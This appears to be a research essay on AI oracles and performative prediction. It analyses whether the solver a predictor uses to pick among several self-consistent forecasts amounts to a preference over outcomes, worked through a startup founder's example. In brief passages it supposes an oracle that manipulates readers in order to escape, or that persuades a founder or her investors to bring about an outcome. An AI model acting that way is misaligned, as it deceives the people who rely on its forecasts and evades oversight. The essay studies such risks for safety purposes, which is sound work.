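# Does letting a predictor choose its own search procedure give it preferences over outcomes?

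## Why several different forecasts can all be correct

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions. Its designers do not intend it to pursue goals. Someone might ask it for the probability that a drug passes its trial or that a bank fails within the year, then use the answer to decide what to do.

The design appeals to people who worry about AI systems that pursue goals. A system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources, so a capable goal-directed system could end up protecting itself and gathering power even if its designers gave it a harmless goal. A system that wanted nothing would have no reason to do either. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor that would forecast what agents will do and what will follow, but would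 not choose its forecasts in order to bring something about. They would train it to approximate the probabilities that a fixed body of evidence supports, and nothing that happens after someone reads a forecast would affect the training. They call such a predictor "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in which outcomes its forecasts bring about.

But the forecasts do bring outcomes about, because people act on them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out that even a perfectly sealed oracle affects the world through its answers. Their main concern is an oracle that manipulates its readers because it wants to escape. They also explain that an oracle without this motive can be "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it", because for some questions, giving an answer is enough to make an unlikely possibility likely.

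### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Social scientists noticed this long before anyone proposed AI oracles. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a sufficiently authoritative economic forecast, once published, would change the activity it described and so make itself wrong. He concluded that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023). They call a prediction's causal influence on its target "performativity", and it can make the prediction more or less accurate. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it.

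Machine learning researchers mostly ignored the effect until 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues founded the field of performative prediction. Researchers in this field still look for a model that minimises error on some data, as is usual in machine learning, but they let the data depend on which model someone deploys.

For a single event the whole effect fits into one curve. Write p for the probability that the oracle announces and g(p) for the probability that the event has once people have heard the announcement. The map g is the reaction function. If nobody cares about the forecast, g is flat: the chance of rain is the same whatever the oracle announces. If people respond, g bends. A forecast is self-consistent when it is still correct after the announcement, which means

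g(p) = p.

Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of g. If we plot the resulting probability against the announced probability, the self-consistent forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a toy market to show how far a self-consistent forecast can be from what would have happened without a forecast. Their example concerns a company's profit rather than a probability, but the idea is the same. The profit is 70% of what it would have been with no forecast, plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicts. If a company would have earned 6 with no forecast and the oracle announces 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so announcing the forecast makes it wrong. The only forecast that is correct once announced is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

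### The proof that one exists

Two papers published in 1954 showed that a self-consistent forecast always exists under a mild condition, continuity, which means that a tiny change in the announced forecast never makes the outcome jump. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied price forecasts. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, where voters may flock to the predicted winner (the bandwagon effect) or rally to the predicted loser (the underdog effect). Both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

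When the forecast is a single probability, a reader can check the theorem by hand. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 1. The curve of g therefore starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. A curve without jumps must touch the diagonal somewhere to do this, and wherever it touches, g(p) = p.

This argument depends on continuity. Suppose a health ministry launches a vaccination campaign whenever the forecast chance of an epidemic is 0.5 or more, and the campaign cuts the chance from 0.9 to 0.1. Then no forecast is correct, because any forecast below 0.5 leaves the chance at 0.9 and any forecast of 0.5 or more lowers it to 0.1.

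Later work qualified the result in other ways. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, moved from a single market to a general model of exchange under uncertainty, and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far the audience will believe the forecast. A correct public prediction might therefore exist, but the forecaster might never learn what it is. Perdomo (2025), however, shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a learner who can publish forecasts and watch the results can efficiently find forecasting rules that stay calibrated despite their own influence, even when the reaction is discontinuous,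 provided the rules may randomise.

The arguments above show that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not that it is the only one. Grunberg later described the result, in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), as the existence of "at least one correct prediction". The pencil-and-paper argument shows why there can be more, since a curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it must cross at least once but may cross down, back up and down again.

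*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) uses Banach's fixed-point theorem to give a standard further condition that guarantees uniqueness. There is exactly one fixed point if the resulting probability always moves by less than some fixed fraction (below 1) of any change in the announcement. The toy market meets this condition because each extra unit of predicted profit adds only 0.6 units to the real profit. Several self-consistent forecasts can exist only if, somewhere, a change in the announcement changes the outcome by at least as much, because between any two points where the curve meets the diagonal, the curve rises by exactly as much as the announcement does.

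Palacio-Vera's model suggests where to expect more than one correct forecast. He divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a road are hermits. If everyone with a stake in a forecast behaves that way, g slopes downwards, and a falling continuous curve can meet the diagonal only once. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Each withdraws because the others seem about to, so a forecast of either collapse or calm can bring about the outcome it predicts.

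### The founder's question

Investors in a young company are probably trackers too. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer as well, and both the money that arrives and the effort everyone puts in depend on it. In his example the reaction function is

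g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(−25p/12 − 25/36).

The formula looks contrived, and Heitzig did pick it for convenience, but its parts are easy to read. Everything after the first p is the error in the forecast, the amount by which the announcement shifts the truth away from itself. Each of the first three brackets is zero at one value, so the error vanishes at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The last bracket is negative for every probability. It sets the size and direction of the error and keeps g rising from 0.05 to 0.95. Some values:

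| Announced chance of success | Chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 0.4 | 0.308 |
| 0.6 | 0.542 |
| 0.75 | 0.739 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 |
| 0.85 | 0.855 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.950 |

Heitzig sets the founder's baseline chance of success, if the oracle gives no answer at all, at 0.4. Announcing 0.4 lowers the chance to about 0.31, so it would be a wrong forecast to give her. The only single numbers that would still be right after she and her investors had read them are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

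The self-consistent forecasts differ in what happens after a small error. Suppose a trial forecast is repeatedly replaced with the chance that would follow from announcing it. Starting from 0.75, this process gives 0.739 and keeps falling until it reaches 0.1. Starting from 0.85, it gives 0.855 and rises slowly to 0.9. A self-consistent forecast is stable if the process returns to it from every nearby starting point, and its basin is the set of all starting points that lead to it. In the founder's case, the basin of 0.1 is every starting point below 0.8, including the baseline of 0.4, and the basin of 0.9 is every starting point above 0.8. The forecast 0.8 is the unstable threshold between them, and the process stays there only if it starts at exactly 0.8.

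The slope of g at each crossing also shows whether small errors shrink or grow. At 0.1 the slope is about 0.49, so each round of correction roughly halves a small error. At 0.9 it is about 0.79, so errors shrink more slowly. At 0.8 it is about 1.17, so errors grow by about a sixth each round. When there are three clean crossings, small errors always grow at the middle one, because the curve starts above the diagonal, drops below it, and has to climb faster than the diagonal to get back above it.

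The terms "stable" and "self-fulfilling prophecy" can mislead here. In performative prediction, a "performatively stable" forecast is optimal for the situation it creates. For a single event under an ordinary scoring rule, this just means the forecast is self-consistent, so 0.8 is performatively stable even though errors around it grow. Below, "stable" refers only to the correction process. "Self-fulfilling prophecy" is also a looser term than it sounds. A forecast that the sun will rise comes true, but nobody would call it self-fulfilling. In a discussion of the post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, one contributor accepts that common usage may require at least two possible fixed points, or points close to being fixed, a condition the founder's case easily meets.

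### What accuracy can and cannot settle

Suppose a predictor tells a thousand founders that their firms each have a 0.1 probability of success, and tells another thousand in identical positions that the probability is 0.9. About a hundred firms in the first group succeed, and about nine hundred in the second. An audit would find both sets of forecasts calibrated, because each group's success rate matched the probability it was given. The audit would not show that the higher forecast led to about eight hundred more successes.

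Calibration is a weak test, so one might hope that a finer measure of accuracy would separate the candidates. A common choice is the logarithmic score. The forecaster receives ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not, so scores are never positive and values closer to zero are better. At a self-consistent forecast the event really does happen with probability p, which makes the expected score

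p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A correct forecast of 0.1 has an expected log score of 0.1 × (−2.303) + 0.9 × (−0.105), or about −0.325 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A correct forecast of 0.9 has the same expected score, because the same two terms are added in the opposite order. For 0.8 it is about −0.500. All three forecasts are exactly right and equally honest, but 0.8 scores lower because an event with that probability is harder to predict than one with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. Perdomo proves a much stronger version of this point for forecasts about many people at once. A rule can be perfectly calibrated and pass every test of whether its forecasts match outcomes, yet explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

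So the logarithmic score rules out the threshold, but it ranks a world in which the firm probably fails equally with one in which it probably succeeds.

The two forecasts tie exactly only because 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from 0.5 and the score treats success and failure alike. If the upper solution had been 0.85, its expected score would have been about −0.423, and 0.1 would have scored higher because the firm's failure would be easier to predict. No founder would accept that as a reason to choose 0.1. (A forecaster who tried to maximise such a score might not stay at a self-consistent forecast, which is a separate problem about incentives.) Allowing a small error makes even more forecasts acceptable. In Heitzig's example, every announcement from 0.78 to 0.91 is within half a percentage point of the chance it produces, so anyone checking forecasts to that precision would accept the entire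 range.

A disinterested predictor does not avoid the problem merely by lacking an interest in the result. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers an oracle that never learned to steer outcomes, because its forecasts could not influence the data it trained on. Such an oracle tries only to match its forecast to its own model of the world, while that model takes account of the forecast. The analysis finds that the only resting places of this process are fixed points, and it makes the safety of the oracle depend on whether there is a unique safe one, or whether one picked at random would probably be safe. For the founder there are three, and the oracle has to report something. (Heitzig's own proposal is to report a set of values instead of a single number.)

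If the predictor reports one number, its search procedure determines which of the three solutions to g(p) = p it reports. That procedure includes the starting point, the method of solving the equation, the path the method follows, and the rules for stopping and breaking ties. A search that starts at 0.4 and corrects itself step by step ends at 0.1, and the firm probably fails. The same search started at 0.85 ends at 0.9, and the firm probably succeeds. Both forecasts are accurate once given, and both score the same. Since accuracy doesn't determine which one is reported, whoever chooses the search procedure may also be choosing whether the firm is likely to succeed.

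## How the search procedure settles which forecast comes out

Heitzig gives the founder's curve but does not compare different solvers on it. The figures for that curve below are therefore new, unpublished calculations from his formula. They assume that the predictor knows g exactly and calculates without error.

Engineers normally choose the parts of a search procedure for speed and reliability. For most equations, only these two qualities matter, because the equation has only one solution.

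### Two solvers from the same start

Suppose the search starts at 0.5, which seems neutral between success and failure. The simplest solver is repeated substitution, the correction process from the previous section, which replaces each trial forecast with the chance it would produce. The forecast falls from 0.5 to 0.417, then to about 0.325. After seven rounds it is about 0.11 and approaching 0.1.

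Newton's method is the textbook alternative. It looks for a point where the error g(p) − p is zero. At each trial forecast it measures the error and the slope of the error, pretends that the error continues in a straight line, and moves to where that line would reach zero:

new p = p − (g(p) − p) / (g′(p) − 1),

where g′(p) is the slope of g at p. At 0.5 the error is −0.0833 and its slope is 0.1778, so the new trial forecast is 0.5 + 0.0833/0.1778, or about 0.969.

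| Round | Repeated substitution | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.969 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.924 |
| 3 | 0.241 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 0.179 | 0.900 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both solvers are reasonable choices, and each starts from 0.5 and finds a forecast that is exactly right once announced. But the firm probably fails if one forecast is announced and probably succeeds if the other is.

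Repeated substitution and Newton's method reach different forecasts because they use different information about the curve. An announcement of 0.5 is too high, so repeated substitution lowers it. Newton's method also uses the slope of the error. The error shrinks as p rises, returning to zero at 0.8, so Newton's method raises the announcement. The slope is shallow, so the first step overshoots 0.8 and lands beyond 0.9. An engineer might well replace repeated substitution with Newton's method just to save computing time, since Newton's method is usually much faster near a solution. That would raise the founder's chance of success from 10% to 90%, and no test of accuracy would detect the change.

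With Newton's method, the result also depends on the starting point, and the dependence is hard to predict. From 0.6, the first step goes to 0.790 and the search settles at 0.8, the unstable threshold that repeated substitution reaches only by starting there. From 0.4, the founder's baseline, the error is still growing slightly as p rises, so the straight line leads to a lower p, and it is so flat that the first step goes to about −4.7. A solver that keeps its trial forecasts between 0 and 1 resets this to 0 and then settles at 0.1. Without the reset, it would converge to −1/3, a fourth solution of the equation that isn't a probability. From 0.41, the line leads to a higher p and the first step goes far above 1, so the solver resets it to 1 and then settles at 0.9.

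Starting points of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give forecasts of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. A difference of one percentage point is enough here to switch the forecast from probable failure to probable success, and nobody could estimate a startup's baseline chance of success that precisely.

### Following a path

A homotopy method starts from an easy problem with a known solution and tracks the solution while gradually deforming the problem into the real one. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2018), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, describe the linear version, which mixes an easy function and the real one in proportions 1 − t and t. The easiest function to begin with is a constant s, whose only fixed point is s itself. For the founder this gives

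p = (1 − t)s + t·g(p).

At t = 0 the equation is p = s. At t = 1 it is p = g(p), the equation we want to solve. In between, it describes an imaginary world in which only a share t of the firm's chance responds to the announcement and the rest stays fixed at s. Starting from s = 0.5, the solution falls to 0.4 at t ≈ 0.52, 0.3 at t ≈ 0.72, 0.2 at t ≈ 0.87 and 0.1 at t = 1.

We can find the endpoint for any start without tracing the path numerically. Rearranging the equation gives

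(1 − t)(p − s) = t(g(p) − p).

When the start s is between 0.1 and 0.8, where g(p) is below p, the right-hand side is negative just after t = 0, so p must drop below s. The path can't return to s or reach 0.1 before t = 1, because only the left-hand side would be zero at s and only the right-hand side would be zero at 0.1. The path therefore stays between 0.1 and s until t = 1, when it must be at a fixed point, and the only one it can reach is 0.1. By the same reasoning, starts below 0.1 rise to 0.1, starts between 0.8 and 0.9 rise to 0.9, and starts above 0.9 fall to 0.9. Every start below 0.8 therefore ends at 0.1, and every start above 0.8 ends at 0.9.

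On this curve, the homotopy takes each starting point to the same forecast as repeated substitution does, but its result differs from that of Newton's method when the starting point is 0.5. Whoever sets s chooses which of the two stable forecasts comes out.

The path can also double back. With s = 0.79, the solution p falls to about 0.74 as t rises to about 0.785. To stay on the path, the solver must then lower t to about 0.765 while p falls to about 0.60, before raising t again and following the path down to 0.1. A program that only ever increases t loses the path at the first turn and has to jump to another solution, here near 0.47. That solution also leads to 0.1, so the founder gets the same forecast either way. In problems with more unknowns, a jump could land on a path that leads to a different solution. Goldberg and colleagues construct problems in which the number of reversals grows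 exponentially with the size of the problem. They also prove that finding the end of a prescribed path can require an extreme amount of computation.

### A path chosen in order to select

Game theorists have used path-following to select a solution deliberately. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone, and many games have several. In *The tracing procedure*, Harsanyi (1975) proposed a way to select one. He and Reinhard Selten later made it the core of a general theory of equilibrium selection.

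Each player begins with a prior belief about what the others will do and plays the best reply to it. This makes the starting game easy to solve, because the best reply doesn't depend on what the others actually do. The procedure then mixes the starting game with the real one, in proportions 1 − t and t, and follows the equilibrium as t goes from 0 to 1. For almost all games the path leads to a single equilibrium, which the theory takes as the solution. The prior belief plays the same role as s in the founder's equation. In *Computation of the Nash Equilibrium Selected by the Tracing Procedure*, Herings and van den Elzen describe the procedure as a way to adjust arbitrary prior beliefs into equilibrium beliefs. Harsanyi and Selten had not provided a way to compute the result, so Herings and van den Elzen supplied a homotopy algorithm. As Herings and Peeters (2006) also point out in *Homotopy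 Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*, the same tool can serve both someone who just wants an equilibrium and someone who wants the one that a particular theory selects.

Harsanyi also had a logarithmic version of the procedure, which approximates the original path, made of joined pieces, with a smooth one that is more efficient to follow (*A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, 2025). Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, work out what a path of this type selects in games where players receive a payoff only if they all choose the same action. Their path starts with every player equally likely to choose each action and gradually gives more weight to the payoffs. With two players, it ends at the action with the largest sum of the square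 roots of the two payoffs, provided there is no tie.

Few people would propose the square-root rule as a principle for choosing outcomes, and it can disagree with better-known principles. Suppose coordinating on action A gives the players payoffs of 16 and 1, while coordinating on B gives them 5 each. The square roots sum to 5 for A and about 4.5 for B, so the path selects A, which also has the higher total. Risk dominance, a standard criterion that in this setting compares the products of the payoffs, favours B by 25 to 16. If B gives each player 7 instead, the path switches to B even though A still has the higher total. With three players, the path doesn't always follow the square-root rule. If one action is better for everyone than each of the others, the path always ends there. But when the players' interests conflict, the choice of path determines whose interests prevail, and working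 out how required a proof.

### When to stop and how to break ties

Computers seldom find an exact solution. They stop searching when the error is small enough, and on the founder's curve they can stop far from the point the search was approaching.

Suppose repeated substitution starts at 0.79, where the error is about 0.0018. If the program accepts errors of up to 0.001, it continues, slowly at first, to about 0.1. If it accepts errors of up to 0.002, it stops at once and reports 0.79, and the firm's real chance becomes 0.788. Relaxing the tolerance by a tenth of a percentage point therefore allows a slightly less accurate forecast and raises the firm's chance of success by almost 70 percentage points. However, a loose stopping rule can also produce a wrong forecast. If the search from 0.5 stops after two rounds, it reports 0.325, which lowers the chance to 0.241.

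A solver might avoid all this by finding every self-consistent forecast, but it then needs a rule for choosing among them. Reporting the one closest to the baseline of 0.4 gives 0.1. Reporting the one closest to 0.5 gives 0.8, the unstable one. Reporting the one with the best expected logarithmic score leaves 0.1 and 0.9 tied, and the program might then keep whichever it found first, or a rounding error might decide between them.

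### A predictor that does not optimise through its own influence

A trained predictor may not contain a hand-written solver. The oracle in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* only adjusts its forecast to fit its beliefs. The forecast p affects the expected score directly, as the number being scored, and indirectly, by changing the event's probability, g(p). With a stop-gradient, the predictor still calculates g(p) but treats the result as a constant when working out which way to move p, so it ignores the indirect effect.

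The analysis models this as a game between two parts of the oracle. One part chooses the forecast p that scores best against the current belief q, and the other sets q to g(p), the chance that would follow from announcing p. Under a strictly proper scoring rule (one whose expected score is highest only for an honest report), the best p is q itself. The game is therefore in equilibrium only when p = q = g(p), so such an oracle can settle only on a self-consistent forecast.

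Which one it settles on depends on how the two parts adjust. If they take turns to respond fully, the forecast moves from p to g(p) each time, which is repeated substitution again. The forecast can also move in small steps that improve the score against the current belief. With the logarithmic score each step is

new p = p + α(g(p) − p) / (p(1 − p)),

where α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. If α is small enough, this process settles at a fixed point from nearby starts whenever the slope of g there is below 1. Repeated substitution has a narrower guarantee, because it also needs the slope to be above −1.

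The learning rate can also change the founder's result. If the forecast starts at 0.98 and α = 0.01, the first step takes it to about 0.962, and it then drifts down to 0.9. With α = 0.2, the first step takes it to about 0.626, which is below the threshold, and it ends at 0.1. The learning rate has nothing to do with the founder or her firm, and neither run optimises the forecast's effect on her.

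*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* also concludes that which fixed point the oracle chooses depends on its initialisation and the details of its search. The paper presents this as an advantage of stop-gradients, because it considers an accidental choice safer than an optimised one. Whether an accidental choice could still amount to a preference is a separate question.

The result also depends on the training method. If training estimates how good each forecast is from the score it eventually earns, including through its effect on the event, there is no stop-gradient and the predictor moves towards whichever forecast scores best. The same can happen less visibly if developers search over many learning algorithms and keep the ones with the highest total score.

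### Searches that happen in the world

Developers often run a version of repeated substitution without thinking of it as a search. They deploy a model, collect data that the model has influenced, retrain on the new data and deploy again. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point from any starting model if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and ε < γ/β. The parameter ε bounds how much the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change. For a single probability scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the slope of g must stay below 1 in absolute value to meet the condition. The slope of the founder's curve reaches about 1.33 near 0.66, so the result doesn't cover her case.

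Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, study learners that can end up in more than one place, and give conditions for working out which starting models lead to which endpoint. In one example, the learner forecasts a single event under squared error, and the reaction function makes both 0 and 1 self-consistent. Their formula puts the dividing line at about 0.23. A learner that starts below it drifts towards 0, where the event never happens, and one that starts above it drifts towards 1, where the event always happens.

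The people asking the question can also be part of the loop. The post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical case in which operators repeatedly ask a predictor the same question. Each time, the predictor accounts for how people will respond to its previous answer, so its answers keep changing until they settle on a fixed point that nobody was looking for.

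The post also describes a predictor that simulates itself simulating itself, and so on, until the innermost copy runs out of computing power and crashes. The copy above it predicts what would happen if no answer came, the next copy up predicts what would happen if that prediction were announced, and so on up through the layers. For the founder, the first prediction would be her baseline of 0.4, and the layers above would give 0.31, then 0.23, falling towards 0.1. The crash sets the starting point of the search, and the available computing power determines how many layers it runs before stopping.

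## When a selection amounts to a preference over outcomes

Suppose four oracles each tell the founder that her chance of success is 0.9.

- One runs Newton's method from 0.5, and 0.9 is simply where that search ends. This is an arbitrary pick.
- One runs repeated substitution from 0.85 for every founder who asks, which usually ends at the higher stable forecast. This is a systematic lean.
- One finds all three self-consistent forecasts and reports whichever makes the firm most likely to succeed. It has a preference over outcomes, because it chooses its answer for the future the answer brings about.
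- One does the same, but if none of its solvers led to 0.9, it would look for another way to make the firm succeed. It optimises for the outcome.

Nobody could tell these oracles apart from the one forecast. The differences appear only when something changes.

One way to test whether a pick was arbitrary is to change a detail of the search that has nothing to do with the firm. With Newton's method, moving the starting point to 0.4 or 0.6 changes the forecast, and nothing in the procedure corrects for the change. An oracle aiming at 0.9 would have switched to another solver.

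A lean toward high or low forecasts becomes visible only across many cases. Suppose many founders each have stable forecasts at 0.1 and 0.9, a rising curve, and a threshold somewhere in between, with the thresholds spread evenly over that range. Repeated substitution ends at 0.9 whenever the threshold lies below its starting point. Starting from 0.85, it gives 0.9 to about 94% of the founders; from 0.5, to half of them; and from 0.4, to 37.5%. The starting point greatly affects these founders, although the procedure takes no account of what happens to them.

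A preference is harder to establish. It takes two tests, and each of them alone gives wrong answers.

### Whether any ranking fits the choices

A ranking of outcomes picks the same item from the same set. If an oracle ranks a 0.9 chance of success above the alternatives, it reports 0.9 whenever 0.9 is among the self-consistent forecasts, however the curve bends in between. So consider a second founder, whose curve has the same three solutions as the first founder's but a different shape:

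k(p) = p − (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

The comparisons between curves in this section are new calculations, like the earlier ones. Here too, 0.1 and 0.9 are stable and 0.8 is the threshold. At 0.5 the error is −0.048 and its slope is 0.16, so Newton's method moves to 0.5 + 0.048/0.16 = 0.8. The search stops there after one step because 0.8 is an exact solution. It reaches 0.8 because 0.5 is halfway between 0.1 and 0.9, and the tangent to a cubic at the midpoint of two of its roots always passes through the third. The first founder's curve has an extra factor, so its tangent at 0.5 misses 0.8 and the search ends at 0.9 instead.

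The same solver, with the same start and identical options, therefore gives one founder 0.9 and the other 0.8, which no ranking of success chances could produce.

A third founder has a threshold of 0.4, so her curve is k with 0.4 in place of 0.8. The table shows what four procedures report to the three founders.

| Procedure | First founder (0.1, 0.8, 0.9) | Second founder (0.1, 0.8, 0.9) | Third founder (0.1, 0.4, 0.9) |
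|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's method from 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Repeated substitution from 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Always the lowest solution | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Whichever solver leads to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Economists describe a chooser by the option it takes from each possible menu, and ask whether some preference relation reproduces all those choices. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state the standard result that, for a finite set of options, such a relation exists if and only if the choices satisfy two consistency conditions, which Amartya Sen called α and β. Condition α requires that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Condition β deals with ties, so it is irrelevant to a procedure that always reports exactly one forecast.

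Repeated substitution from 0.5 takes 0.1 from the first founder's menu and 0.9 from the third's. Both menus contain 0.1 and 0.9. By α, each of them would have to be the choice from the pair {0.1, 0.9}, and only one of them can be. (A curve that crosses the diagonal cleanly never has exactly two solutions, but a ranking would still have to put one of the pair first.)

The oracle in the last row uses Newton's method from 0.5 for the first founder, repeated substitution from 0.85 for the second and repeated substitution from 0.5 for the third. The outcome is the same every time, and a ranking with 0.9 at the top reproduces all three choices. An engineer who looked only at the oracle's record of solvers might see no pattern.

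### Why nearly anything can look like a preference

The ranking test depends on what counts as the same option. In a standard example, a diner chooses steak from a menu of steak, chicken and frog's legs, but chooses chicken when the frog's legs are removed. This breaks α, because removing an option the diner didn't choose changes the choice. The diner may still be sensible. A kitchen that serves frog's legs probably knows how to cook a steak, so the steak on the longer menu is probably better.

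Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused", because nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. One possible reply is that conditions like α only ever applied to changes of menu that give the chooser no new information about how desirable the options are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, this reply probably doesn't help much, since it is unclear how to identify those changes without using external criteria of the same kind.

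Theorists can also explain choices by preferences over whole sets of alternatives instead of single ones, as Brandt and Harrenstein (2009) do in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*.

This flexibility makes it easy to find a preference in Newton's method. If we describe its options as "a 0.9 chance of success on the first founder's curve" and "a 0.8 chance of success on the second founder's curve", no option ever appears on two menus, so nothing the method does can contradict a ranking. But we can do the same for every procedure that reports one of its options, so we can't use this kind of preference to identify which procedures are dangerous.

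I think we can avoid this problem by fixing the description of outcomes before looking at the choices, then asking whether the ranking predicts new choices. "A higher chance of success is better" predicts what the last oracle in the table will report to a fourth founder. But we would have to run Newton's method to find out which option on her menu comes first in the ranking constructed to fit that method.

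Failing the test for success chances rules out only a ranking of success chances. An oracle might still rank outcomes by something the description omits. For example, if the second founder's investors had their pensions at stake and the first founder's did not, an oracle that ranked outcomes by investors' losses could treat the two menus differently.

### Swapping the futures

The ranking test is also too easy to pass. The rule "always report the lowest solution" passes because it ranks 0.1 above every higher solution. But a programmer might write that rule to break ties, without considering the founder, so it would be odd to conclude that the program prefers her firm to fail.

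We can test this by keeping the first founder's curve but having it describe the chance that a firm *fails*. The available numbers are still 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, but each now leads to the opposite outcome. The lowest-solution rule still reports 0.1, and this time the firm probably succeeds. The rule favors low numbers, and whether that helps or harms a firm depends on how the question is phrased. The oracle that prefers success changes its answer from 0.9 to 0.1, because 0.1 is now the forecast under which the firm is most likely to succeed.

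A preference over outcomes differs from a lean towards one answer because it would lead the oracle to switch answers if their consequences were swapped. The philosopher Francesco Guala defends a similar view of preferences in economics. He argues that they are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different causes, rather than mental states or mere regularities in behaviour. On this view, we can determine whether an oracle has a preference by asking whether its choice would change if its beliefs about the consequences changed, without deciding whether it feels anything.

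One might now want a rule with neither a lean towards particular numbers nor a preference between the two futures. Such a rule would have to meet two conditions. It looks only at the curve, so the same curve gets the same number whatever the event is. And its answers about an event and its negation fit together, so if it would report p for success it would report 1 − p for failure. (Heitzig calls a rule "value-symmetric" if relabelling p as 1 − p changes nothing.)

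For some curves these conditions leave only one possible forecast. Take

g(p) = 3p² − 2p³,

whose self-consistent forecasts are 0, ½ and 1. Suppose it gives a firm's chance of success after an announcement, and suppose the baseline is ½, so that the baseline doesn't favour either side. Announcing a chance q of failure is the same as announcing a chance 1 − q of success. The chance of failure that follows is therefore

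1 − g(1 − q) = 1 − 3(1 − q)² + 2(1 − q)³ = 3q² − 2q³ = g(q).

The question about failure has the same curve as the question about success. The rule must therefore report the same number r for both, by the first condition, and the two reports must add up to 1, by the second. So r + r = 1, and r = ½.

This result is awkward because ½ is the unstable forecast (the slope of g there is 1.5) and the least informative of the three. A correct forecast of 0 or 1 has a perfect expected log score of 0, while a correct forecast of ½ scores −0.693. A predictor following a fully even-handed rule has to give this founder even odds on her firm's fate, when a forecast of 0 or 1 would have made the outcome certain.

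The proof assumes that the rule always reports one definite number. A rule can avoid the proof's conclusion by abstaining, picking 0 or 1 with equal probability, or reporting a set such as {0, 1}. Any other answer breaks one of the conditions. Repeated substitution from 0.4 gives 0 for both questions, so the firm is certain to fail if its founder asks about success and certain to succeed if she asks about failure. These two answers don't sum to 1, and the procedure favours low numbers. An oracle that reports 1 for success and 0 for failure gives answers that do sum to 1, but it has to distinguish success from failure.

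The original founder's curve isn't its own mirror image, so the two conditions don't settle her case. Newton's method meets both conditions when it starts from 0.5, reporting 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure. With a fixed start of 0.4, it breaks the second condition because it reports 0.1 for success but 0.2 for failure, which implies an 80% chance of success.

### Working towards an outcome

We can separate a preference from optimisation by taking away the oracle's choice of solver. If its operators allow only repeated substitution from 0.4, the first founder gets 0.1. An oracle that only ranks the available answers reports 0.1, because it is the only one. An oracle that optimises for her success looks for another way to bring it about. It might persuade her to ask a different question, or tell her investors something that moves the curve. The difference is partly one of degree, since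 an oracle that tries solvers until one gives 0.9 is already optimising, though only over a short list.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that an oracle shows a sign of aim when it reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would be extremely unlikely to reach. Checking for this sign doesn't require access to the oracle's intentions. Giving twenty founders in a row the higher stable forecast might seem to fit, since that would happen about once in a million times if each forecast were equally likely to be high or low.

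But a search that has a lean, without aiming at any outcome, can produce the same run. For the population of founders above, repeated substitution starting from 0.85 would give 0.9 to twenty founders in a row more than a quarter of the time. The run is evidence that the search aims at an outcome only if we already know what the search would do without such an aim.

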